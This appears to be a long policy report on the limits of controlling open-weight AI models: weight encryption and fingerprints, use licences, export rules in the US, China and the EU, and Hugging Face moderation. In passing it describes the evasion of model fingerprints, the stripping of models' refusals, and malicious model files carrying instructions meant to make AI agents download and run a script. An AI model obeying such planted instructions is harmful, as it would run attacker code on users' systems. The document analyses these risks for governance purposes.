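If 10% of requests go unreported, the chance that 50 tests all miss them is about 0.5%. Cheng and colleagues could put roughly 1,000 fingerprints into a model with about 7 billion parameters without much loss of accuracy. In their tests, about half or more of the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. If exactly half survived and the inspectors did not know which, the chance of escaping 50 tests would rise to about 8%.

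These figures apply to a company that isn't trying to defeat the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues, several of whom also worked on OML, completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. OML 1.0 may help a developer collect payment from businesses that operate openly and want to keep their deposits. It does little about a criminal who runs a private copy, because inspectors can't query that copy.

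Even a perfect lock would leak something through its answers. Someone can collect a model's authorised answers and train another model to imitate them. If N is the number of answers, ε the error that the imitator will accept and δ the chance that the imitation fails, Cheng and colleagues show that an ideal learner will succeed if:

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

Here d measures how complex the model is and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, but fewer answers might also be enough, so a cap just below that number doesn't guarantee safety. The owner also has to apply the cap to all customers together, since several could pool their answers.

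### One readable copy

All these arrangements fail once someone obtains a decrypted copy, because that person can run it on an ordinary computer and share it without a key. The risk grows with the number of places that run the model. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten places and 63% with a thousand. A quorum of nine does not reduce this risk, because each approved machine decrypts the whole model.

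*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes building a lock into the model, so that stolen weights would work poorly without authorisation. The lock would have to withstand people who can study and retrain the weights for as long as they like, and built-in safeguards have often failed under those conditions.

The weights may also leak before the developer encrypts them. Models are normally readable during training, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the protection. They suggest either destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready or training the model inside protected hardware from the start.

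A developer can check the key service's log for unexpected requests, but the log won't show use of a stolen decrypted copy, which requires no key. The developer may learn of the theft only if someone publishes the weights or offers the model openly enough to be identified by its fingerprints.

Encryption also cannot restrict the use of weights that are already public. If Z.AI encrypted the successor to GLM-5.3, everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep using it to write exploits. Encryption would restrict access only to the capabilities the new model added, and its legitimate users would lose most of the freedoms of an open release.

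## Licences that restrict use

A developer who attaches a behavioural-use licence to a model permits people to copy and modify it but forbids listed uses. Unlike encryption, which stops people from using the weights without a key, a licence leaves the weights readable, so the developer relies on the law and hopes that people will obey the licence or at least fear a lawsuit.

The developer grants permission to run, alter and share the model, except for a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must bind the next person to the same list, which would otherwise cover only those who got the model directly from the developer. Many licences also let the developer withdraw permission from someone who breaks the terms.

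### Four licences compared

BigScience (2022), an international research project, wrote an early licence of this kind for its language model BLOOM. The licence forbids 13 uses, including harassing people, giving medical advice and predicting that someone will commit a crime. It counts a model trained on BLOOM's answers to perform similarly as a derivative, even if the model's maker never copied BLOOM's weights.

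Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) refers users to a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy forbids users to misuse the model or let others misuse it. It also gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to Llama 4 models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which forbids no uses. But some of the smaller models it released alongside R1 were fine-tuned versions of Llama, so Meta's terms still applied to those. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes that DeepSeek's early releases had come with a custom licence that restricted use.

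Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes terms that resemble the MIT licence, with extra duties for large businesses.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Commercial limits | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 13 listed uses | None | Bind recipients to the use limits, give them the licence and mark changed files |
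| Llama 4 (2025) | Listed in Meta's separate policy | Firms with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Give recipients the licence and display "Built with Llama" |
| MIT, used for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | None | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text with each copy |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None in the reported terms | Firms that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year need a separate agreement | Large commercial users must meet a branding requirement |

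Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. BigScience made its copyright licence irrevocable, with no general right to terminate it. But the licence grants permission "subject to" its terms, so a court might still find that a forbidden use falls outside that permission.

None of BLOOM's 13 restrictions mentions weapons or cyberattacks. The ban on illegal uses covers most such cases, but it does little more to deter someone already risking prison. BigScience's licence also doesn't forbid removing a model's refusals, and it expressly allows fine-tuning. Someone could therefore publish an "uncensored" version of BLOOM without breaking the licence, as long as they passed on the terms.

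*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with acceptable-use policies were taking a growing share of downloads on Hugging Face from models with fully open licences. In 2026, however, some prominent new licences protected revenue. The Financial Express article *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes a $20 million threshold in the licence for Meta's model, similar to Moonshot AI's. Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, links this release to Meta's effort to win developers back from Chinese rivals.

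### The dispute over "open source"

In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman argued that people should be free to run, study, change and share software. According to Mondaq's *The Future Of "Open Source" In The Age Of AI*, a group of engineers founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in 1998 to promote the practical benefits of sharing code. Its Open Source Definition rules out licences that discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity, for example by barring use in business or genetic research. The OSI mainly wanted to prevent licences from excluding commercial users. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI likewise requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

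A list of forbidden uses fails this test even if every item is sensible. A practical argument for this strictness is that programmers often combine parts from hundreds of projects and would otherwise have to obey every author's list at once. Reasonable-looking rules can also have unintended effects. For example, BLOOM's users must disclose that its text is machine-generated. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion opened by BigScience member yjernite, a researcher objected that this rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, because labelling the text would reveal where the message was hidden.

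Advocates reply that developers understand their own systems and should have a say in how others use them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) presents licences as a way, alongside legislation, to turn ethical guidelines into enforceable duties. These advocates also define "open" differently. The description of the *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License* defines it as free access and flexible reuse, with restrictions for certain critical situations.

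Standard wording could make such licences easier to combine. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined the licences of more than 170,000 model repositories and found growing use of behavioural restrictions but no single standard. It recommends common clauses, while allowing special ones in fields such as medicine. Common clauses would address much of the practical complaint, but not the objection that authors should have no power over what others do with shared work.

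### How often the terms disappear

The duty to pass on the terms works only if people carry it out. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed popular models from Hugging Face into programs on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They searched GitHub for the names of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", checked that each program's code used the model, and compared the model's licence with the program's.

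Jewitt and colleagues found, using their own rules, that the model's licence conflicted with the program's in 35.5% of 362,424 links. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI and the program had a permissive one. Under a set of rules from the European Union, only 3.2% of links had conflicts. The researchers argue, plausibly, that such rules miss restrictions found only in AI licences, but the difference shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict.

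A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to a program, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 programs. Among chains where every licence was known, an AI licence on the model also appeared on the program only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 programs with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, 314 had dropped its AI licence.

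These figures cover only labels, so they don't show that anyone put a model to a forbidden use. Some of the missing labels may not be breaches. If a program downloads a model from Hugging Face each time someone installs it, the programmer has not passed on any weights, and the duty to attach the terms may not apply. The 2026 study needed to know each model's training data to build its chains, but only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare it. Neither study followed terms from a base model to its fine-tuned versions.

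People often neglect even the light duties of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit by the same group, found the full licence text with only 4.2% of 4,077 models labelled permissive, compared with 92% of programs. Given this gap, many model publishers may not know that they need to include the text, and better tools could help. The 2025 study estimated that changing the program's licence would resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and programs, but that would not stop someone from removing the terms on purpose.

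### Whether copyright protects weights

If someone passes on a model without its licence terms, whether the developer can sue the people who receive it depends on whether copyright covers the weights. A contract generally binds only people who agreed to it. Meta treats anyone who uses Llama 4 as having agreed to its terms, but a person who receives an unlabelled copy from a stranger could say they never saw them. Copyright applies without any agreement, so if it protects the weights, that person has no right to copy them without a licence, and the developer can sue. If it does not, the developer may have a claim only against whoever removed the terms.

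Michael Dolan, a senior legal executive at the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. American copyright law requires a human author, and a training program, not a person, calculates the weights. A developer could answer that people shaped the weights by choosing the training data, the model's design and the training settings. But nobody chose any individual weight or could have predicted it, so this argument is harder to make than for a computer program.

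Meta licenses Llama 4 under its "intellectual property or other rights", wording that doesn't depend on whether copyright covers the weights. The code that comes with a model is easier to protect, but a user can replace it with other software. Trade-secret law is little help, since the developer has published the weights.

The uncertainty affects careful users too. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says that unfamiliar and unclear restrictions create legal risks that a real open-source licence does not. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for models that covers weights, code, documentation and data together. NVIDIA plans to use it for four families of models. The licence makes it clearer what users may do by dropping the behavioural restrictions.

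### From a breach to a remedy

If a company fine-tuned BLOOM and sold it as a medical chatbot without saying which model it used, the company would breach BLOOM's licence, which forbids medical advice. BigScience would have to complete several steps before it could act on the breach.

The licensor would first have to notice that the chatbot, though public, is connected with BLOOM, which is not public knowledge. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers lack good ways to monitor whether people follow behavioural restrictions. Meta asks the public to report violations, which may alert it to a visible product but is unlikely to reveal what someone does with a private copy.

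BigScience would then need to know whom to sue. A registered company can be identified by its name and address, but if an anonymous account had published the model, BigScience would probably need a court order to get records from a platform or internet provider, and those records might lead only to a false name.

The next step is to prove that the chatbot derives from BLOOM. If the company had published its weights, experts could compare them with BLOOM's. Otherwise they would have to infer the connection from the chatbot's answers or persuade a court to order access. Secret fingerprints can help, unless the company has found a way to evade them. If the company had only trained its own model on BLOOM's answers, there would be no copied weights to find.

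BigScience would also have to establish a right to sue. The licence names the licensor as the "participants of BigScience", so a court might have to determine which of them own anything in the model. Those owners could then claim breach of contract, copyright infringement or both. BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, tried to strengthen the copyright claim by making the whole licence conditional on obeying the use restrictions. This may not be enough in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Giving medical advice is not one of those rights, so a user who broke the licence that way might be liable only for breach of contract.

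Meta can more easily decide where to sue because its licence specifies California law and California's courts. BLOOM's licence names neither, so the parties could dispute both before the case begins. Under either licence, a judgment is worth little unless the defendant has money or property in a country that will enforce it.

A court could order the company to stop or to pay damages. Damages may be small, because BigScience gives BLOOM away and would struggle to show that it had lost money. If the court ordered the company to delete the model, it would be hard to check that the company had done so. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no remote access to a copy on someone else's computer.

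Every step has to succeed. If there are six and each has a 70% chance, independently of the others, the chance of reaching a remedy is:

0.7^6 ≈ 12%

Courts enforce licences for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a court in Milan held that a company had lost its software licence by ignoring the terms, which made its commercial distribution an infringement. They also describe how a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of pirated books. Neither case tested a ban on harmful uses of a model.

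### Whom a licence can influence

A licence works best on organisations that have something to lose. A large company has lawyers who read the terms, customers who ask about them and assets that a court can seize. It may avoid a use that the licence might forbid, even if the developer would probably lose in court, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

Cloud providers can pass licence terms on to their customers. Databricks, which offers models to business customers, lists each model's licence and use policy and makes customers responsible for following them. A hosting platform may also remove a model that breaches its licence.

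Moonshot AI's commercial terms could give it more practical control than BLOOM's list of forbidden uses gives BigScience. Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own equipment, and a large firm needs a separate agreement to run it for paying customers. Moonshot AI could use that agreement to require filters for dangerous requests, though the published clause does not require them. Hosts with less than $20 million in annual revenue need no agreement, so such a requirement would cover only part of the market.

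Criminals have little reason to obey a licence. The attackers who stole data from South Korean financial firms were already breaking the law, and a ban on hacking in DeepSeek's licence would have added only a remote risk of a civil suit. States can ignore a licence even when their use of a model becomes public. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a military academy, had used one of Meta's Llama models to build a chatbot for military purposes. Meta said its policy did not allow this, but the company could not take the model back.

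## Government controls before and after publication

A government can forbid publication, whereas a developer that relies on a licence can sue only after someone has broken it. Before a release, the government usually has to deal with only one company, whose location is known. It can demand the company's test results, order it to wait and fine it if it refuses. After a release, the government can still give orders to hosting platforms, computing providers and users, but only if they are on its territory or have property it can seize.

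### Published information in American export law

The US Commerce Department restricts sensitive goods, software and technical information through the Export Administration Regulations. Sending a controlled file abroad counts as an export, and so does showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. But under section 734.7, the regulations no longer apply to most information once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example on an open website.

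In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending these export controls to AI models. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but it did not cover published weights. A company might therefore have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them for the whole world. An essay on the forum LessWrong calls this the open-weight paradox. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes.

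Exempting published information makes sense because a licence can't bring back what everyone already has, and because scientists might otherwise need permission to publish ordinary research. A ban on publishing could also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could claim the same protection for weights, although people can't read weights the way programmers read code. The exemption does not cover some encryption software, which Commerce controls even after publication, and Commerce could try to write a similar exception for dangerous models.

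American export law also applies far outside the United States. Cremean (2026) lists the main tools, including restrictions on particular users and uses, and the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology. These tools can still apply to a chip as it moves from one country to another. They are much less useful for a published file, because the exemption generally removes it from the regulations wherever it was made.

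### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Lawfare describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model itself, rather than on the chips used to train one.

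The next day Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Z.AI must have prepared the release before it knew of the order, so the order did not cause it. Commerce needed only to write to one company to stop people from using Anthropic's models, but to stop people from using GLM-5.2 a week later, it would have had to find everyone who had downloaded the file.

The order was also easy to reverse. Anthropic still had the weights and servers it needed to restore access, and a trade digest from the city of Shenzhen reported on 6 July that Commerce had revoked the order. Mistakenly blocking a hosted model deprives customers of some weeks of use, which harms them, especially foreign security teams that relied on the model. But a government that mistakenly allows a dangerous download cannot correct its error in the same way.

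Commerce's legal case was not strong. According to an essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, letting a foreigner use a hosted model may not export anything, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its answers. But under the regulations, theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A court might think weights resemble object code more than source code.

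Anthropic's compliance therefore shows how much influence a government has over a large domestic company that runs its own model, even when the law is uncertain, but not that Commerce would have won in court.

### What remains after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints, the places where many users depend on a few suppliers. For a hosted model, the obvious chokepoint is the company that runs it. For a downloaded model, the most likely ones are the large platforms that distribute the file and the suppliers of the hardware needed to run it. Small models offer fewer chokepoints because people can run them on ordinary computers.

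Just Security is more pessimistic about export controls. It accepts that they can impose costs and delays in a field such as chip-making equipment, but doubts they can hold back a technology that people in many countries share and adapt. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to gain time. A delay of a few months could let software companies fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, even if it had no effect on which country leads in AI.

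After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered three ways to restrict Chinese open models, according to Lawfare:

- It could put Moonshot AI on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to sell it controlled American goods. This would hurt the developer, but it would not remove a single copy of Kimi K3.
- An executive order could make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would reach many copies and make the model harder to find, though platforms abroad could continue to offer it.
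- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". They could stop Americans from doing business with the company, but American sanctions law has an exemption for "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a platform could try the same argument for weights.

More than 230 other companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in opposing broad restrictions. By October the proposals seemed to have had little practical effect. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still referred to potential American sanctions, and reported that Z.AI was offering its products through American cloud services, including Amazon's.

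### China's draft export rules

China's government can act earlier than America's because several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the 40 in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, of which 6 would be banned and 17 would need a licence.

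The proposed bans include AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools that help find software flaws would need a licence above certain benchmarks, presumably because defenders use them too. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an international law firm, lists three ways in which a large model's weights, source code and design could also come to need one:

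- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations. One reason is that many Chinese models, like Kimi K3, use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. A common estimate allows six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text, so to reach the threshold Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have needed about:

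10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

The parameter threshold covers Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models, but nothing from DeepSeek or Z.AI. It therefore excludes Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The top-ten test might still cover GLM-5.3, but the draft does not say whose ranking counts, and ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree. A developer could also avoid the threshold by designing its next model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

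### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

In answers to journalists, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) treated open-source release as one kind of technology export, but one that would qualify for automatic licensing and could go ahead more or less as soon as the developer reported it. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. For a model in the restricted category, the ministry's answers amount to this:

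| How a Chinese developer supplies the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Customers use it through an API, an app or a website | Not a technology export |
| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | Not a technology export |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export that can qualify for automatic licensing |
| The developer publishes the weights | An export that can qualify for automatic licensing |
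| The developer installs it on other servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

In China, as in the United States, installing a model on one foreign customer's servers could require more scrutiny than releasing it to everyone. But the Chinese government would at least hear about a release beforehand, while American export law generally does not require advance notice.

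Automatic licensing would apply only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a banned hacking tool. Akin reads the public-domain exemption as covering every AI entry in the draft, including the banned ones. If someone published a banned tool illegally, China might be able to punish the publisher, but people who shared the public copy could argue that the export rules no longer covered it.

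The licensing rules remain a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposed in early December. One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register before transferring any listed technology abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count licensing model weights to foreign users as such a transfer. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list.

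Registration has not stopped releases so far. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), a Chinese state-media account reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. State media had a reason to reassure the industry, but two quick approvals are consistent with what the ministry had said. ChinaTalk warns of a different danger: companies may hurry to publish large models before the final rules arrive, because weights already public by then would be exempt. A cluster of releases shortly before the deadline would suggest that the draft had sped up the spread it was meant to control.

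### Beijing's competing aims

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that China's leaders were committed to both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster warned against quoting only the part about open source.

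Webster saw several benefits for China in open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that lack the chips to both train new models and serve every customer themselves. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so he concluded that it did not consider the risks unacceptable.

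Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change this, because China already checks identities online and monitors the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to do so. The ban proposed two months later on AI tools for attacking critical systems fits that prediction.

ChinaTalk classes China's controls on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and their thresholds for size and ranking measure commercial value at least as much as danger. A government that wants to protect trade secrets has little reason to stop a company from publishing weights it has chosen to give away, so these controls may not lead China to hold back dangerous models.

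### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU has few developers of leading open models, so its AI Act relies on the EU's control over access to the European market. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based.

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from keeping technical documents ready for regulators and from supplying information to businesses that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let people use, change and share them freely. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with limits based on the number of users, so Llama 4 would probably not qualify, while a model under the MIT licence could.

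The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Chinese threshold, and the Commission can also designate models that used less. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25, would exceed the European threshold, so their developers would have to notify the Commission, test the models against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can do most of this before publication, but afterwards it can report only the incidents it hears about.

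The Act contains no general ban on publishing the weights of such a model. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there if its model poses systemic risk. A company with European customers has strong reason to comply, but a foreign developer with no European business could ignore a fine. Even a developer that obeyed a recall order could withdraw only its own copy, not those others had already downloaded.

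The Commission has less power over a foreign host. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms that serve Europeans to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. But a model is not illegal just because it is dangerous, so someone would have to show which law the file or its publication had broken.

### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10^25 calculations, and wants to publish it on an American platform. Once it is published, a programmer in Germany alters the model so that it no longer refuses requests, then uploads the new version.

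China has the most power before the weights are published. Under the interim rules the company would probably have to register, and under the draft it would need a licence, which it could expect to receive automatically. If officials were worried about the model, they could press the company to delay publication. Once the weights were on the American platform, China could order the company to take down its own page but could not give orders to the platform.

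Current US export rules would allow the platform to host the model because its weights are public. The US government could ask the platform to remove the file, prosecute Americans who used the model to commit a crime, or adopt the proposed rule on host liability and defend it in court. None of these steps would bind the programmer in Germany.

The Commission could demand safety tests from the Chinese company, because the model is above the European threshold. European and Chinese law could then conflict, because the Act lets the Commission ask for access to a model's source code, while the Chinese draft would require a licence to send that code abroad. Access through an API would avoid this conflict, since China does not propose to treat it as an export, but it would not let European testers see how easily someone could alter the weights.

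The German programmer might escape the Act's rules for developers entirely. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on those duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Here, a third is about 6.7 × 10^24 calculations. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours of chip time. If each chip did 10^15 calculations a second, a similar job would need:

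2,200 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 calculations

That is more than 800 times too small to meet the threshold. The rule sensibly protects people who make minor changes, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. German criminal law forbids making or distributing programs whose purpose is to break into computers, but prosecutors would have to prove that this was the purpose of a model that can also write poetry and repair code.

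If the programmer moved to a fourth country, Germany would need that country's help. Companies can also move. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, relocated to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but ChinaTalk reports that a Chinese security review led the parties to reverse the deal. China could do this because it still had influence over the company, its founders or its technology. It would have none over a stranger in Singapore who had downloaded a model.

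States also object when other states apply their laws abroad. In January 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the American controls on model weights as an extension of jurisdiction over third parties, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains that China's own Export Control Law covers transfers out of the country and controlled items that Chinese citizens and companies provide to foreigners. A manufacturer that ships a robot containing a Chinese model to Europe may have to follow both Chinese and European rules, and lawyers disagree about whether each later software update is a new export.

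### What an international agreement would have to add

Governments already coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and technologies. It would be a poor basis for controlling open models because China is not a member and the arrangement exempts software and technology in the public domain, much as American law does.

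A useful agreement would have to apply before publication. Its members could agree on which abilities are too dangerous to release, require developers to give notice, and set a waiting period in which other countries could test the model. China's registration system could provide the notice if developers had to report whether their models have dangerous abilities and China shared those reports with other countries. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came four days before the deadline for releasing its weights, and the waiting period would have to be longer than that.

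After publication, speed would matter most. A court order from abroad can take months to enforce, while people can download even Kimi K3 in a few hours. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a partial precedent. Its members keep contact points open day and night and can ask one another to preserve computer evidence quickly. An agreement on AI could use similar contacts to ask platforms in every member country to suspend a file while experts examined it. It would also need to judge altered models by what they can do, so that the rules still applied to someone who used little computing to strip a model's safeguards.

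Countries would need a reason to join an agreement and stay in it. A state outside it could attract developers and platforms that wanted to avoid the rules, and one such state would be enough to keep a file available. Members could respond by limiting that state's access to chips or cloud services. China is also offering incentives, but for sharing technology. The ministry promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint work and training.

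A government could abuse fast removal across borders by claiming that a model critical of it is dangerous and asking other countries to suspend it. Chinese rules already require political censorship of AI services at home. Members could reduce this risk by accepting requests only for models with abilities on a short list, such as help with biological weapons, and by requiring test results that the platform's own government could reproduce. However, people could keep downloading the model during those checks.

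## Removal and access checks on hosting platforms

A hosting platform can take a model down without a treaty or court order because it owns the servers and sets its own rules, but it can delete only its own copy. How much a removal achieves depends on how many people already have the file and whether the platform recognises the model when someone uploads it again.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as quoted in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can also act against new risks that the policy doesn't list, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. The policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas' record, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, still showed that version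 in October 2026.

### Checks before a download

Hugging Face has verified the profiles of large companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia since 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*. Visitors can therefore tell which account is genuine, but others can still publish under a similar name. A scan found fake accounts posing as Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. In May 2026, a security company found malware in a repository (a project's folder on the platform) that imitated an OpenAI release. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

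Model signing would make such imitations easier to spot. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a file after signing. Anyone who looked for OpenAI's signature on the fake release would not have found one.

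A signature proves where a file came from, not that it is safe. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five repositories on Hugging Face with malicious model files, most of them advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that two contained a Windows trojan, a malicious program hidden in a file that looks useful. The other three contained instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. If the uploaders had signed these files, the signatures would have been valid.

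The next check is an automated scan for code that could harm the user's computer. Users can see the results before they download a model, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*. However, heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that passed the scans. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format, and one scanner apparently did not recognise the file type.

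Even a perfect scan of this kind would not show whether a model can help someone write an exploit, because the weights behind that ability look ordinary. The platform would have to run the model on a set of tests to find out, which would take little compute for a small model but a lot for one the size of Kimi K3.

A publisher on Hugging Face can also require users to request access, which means logging in, sharing contact details and accepting the publisher's terms. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time. This gives the publisher a record of who downloaded the model and discourages some casual users. However, people who strip a model's safeguards have little reason to require access requests, and anyone who has the file can upload it elsewhere without them. Most models on Hugging Face can be downloaded without an account, according to the French technology site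 Clubic.

### Reports, removals and appeals

Hugging Face relies partly on users to report problems with models that are already online. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem. This opens a public discussion where others can add evidence, but it also alerts the uploader and anyone else who wants the model that it may soon be removed.

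After reviewing a report, staff can ask the uploader to change the content, lower its ranking, label it as unsuitable for some audiences or disable access to it. They can also suspend or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* notes that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for deciding complaints about suspensions.

Uploaders can appeal by email, and ConductAtlas notes that users in the EU can then go to a certified out-of-court body. The timetable is clearer for copyright disputes, where the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action after an uploader formally contests a claim.

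A case from July 2025 suggests that reports did not always lead to prompt or complete removals. Journalists had found models on Hugging Face designed to make pornographic images of real people, which the policy forbids without those people's consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after another news site had exposed the problem. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them.

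### What Hugging Face removed and what it left

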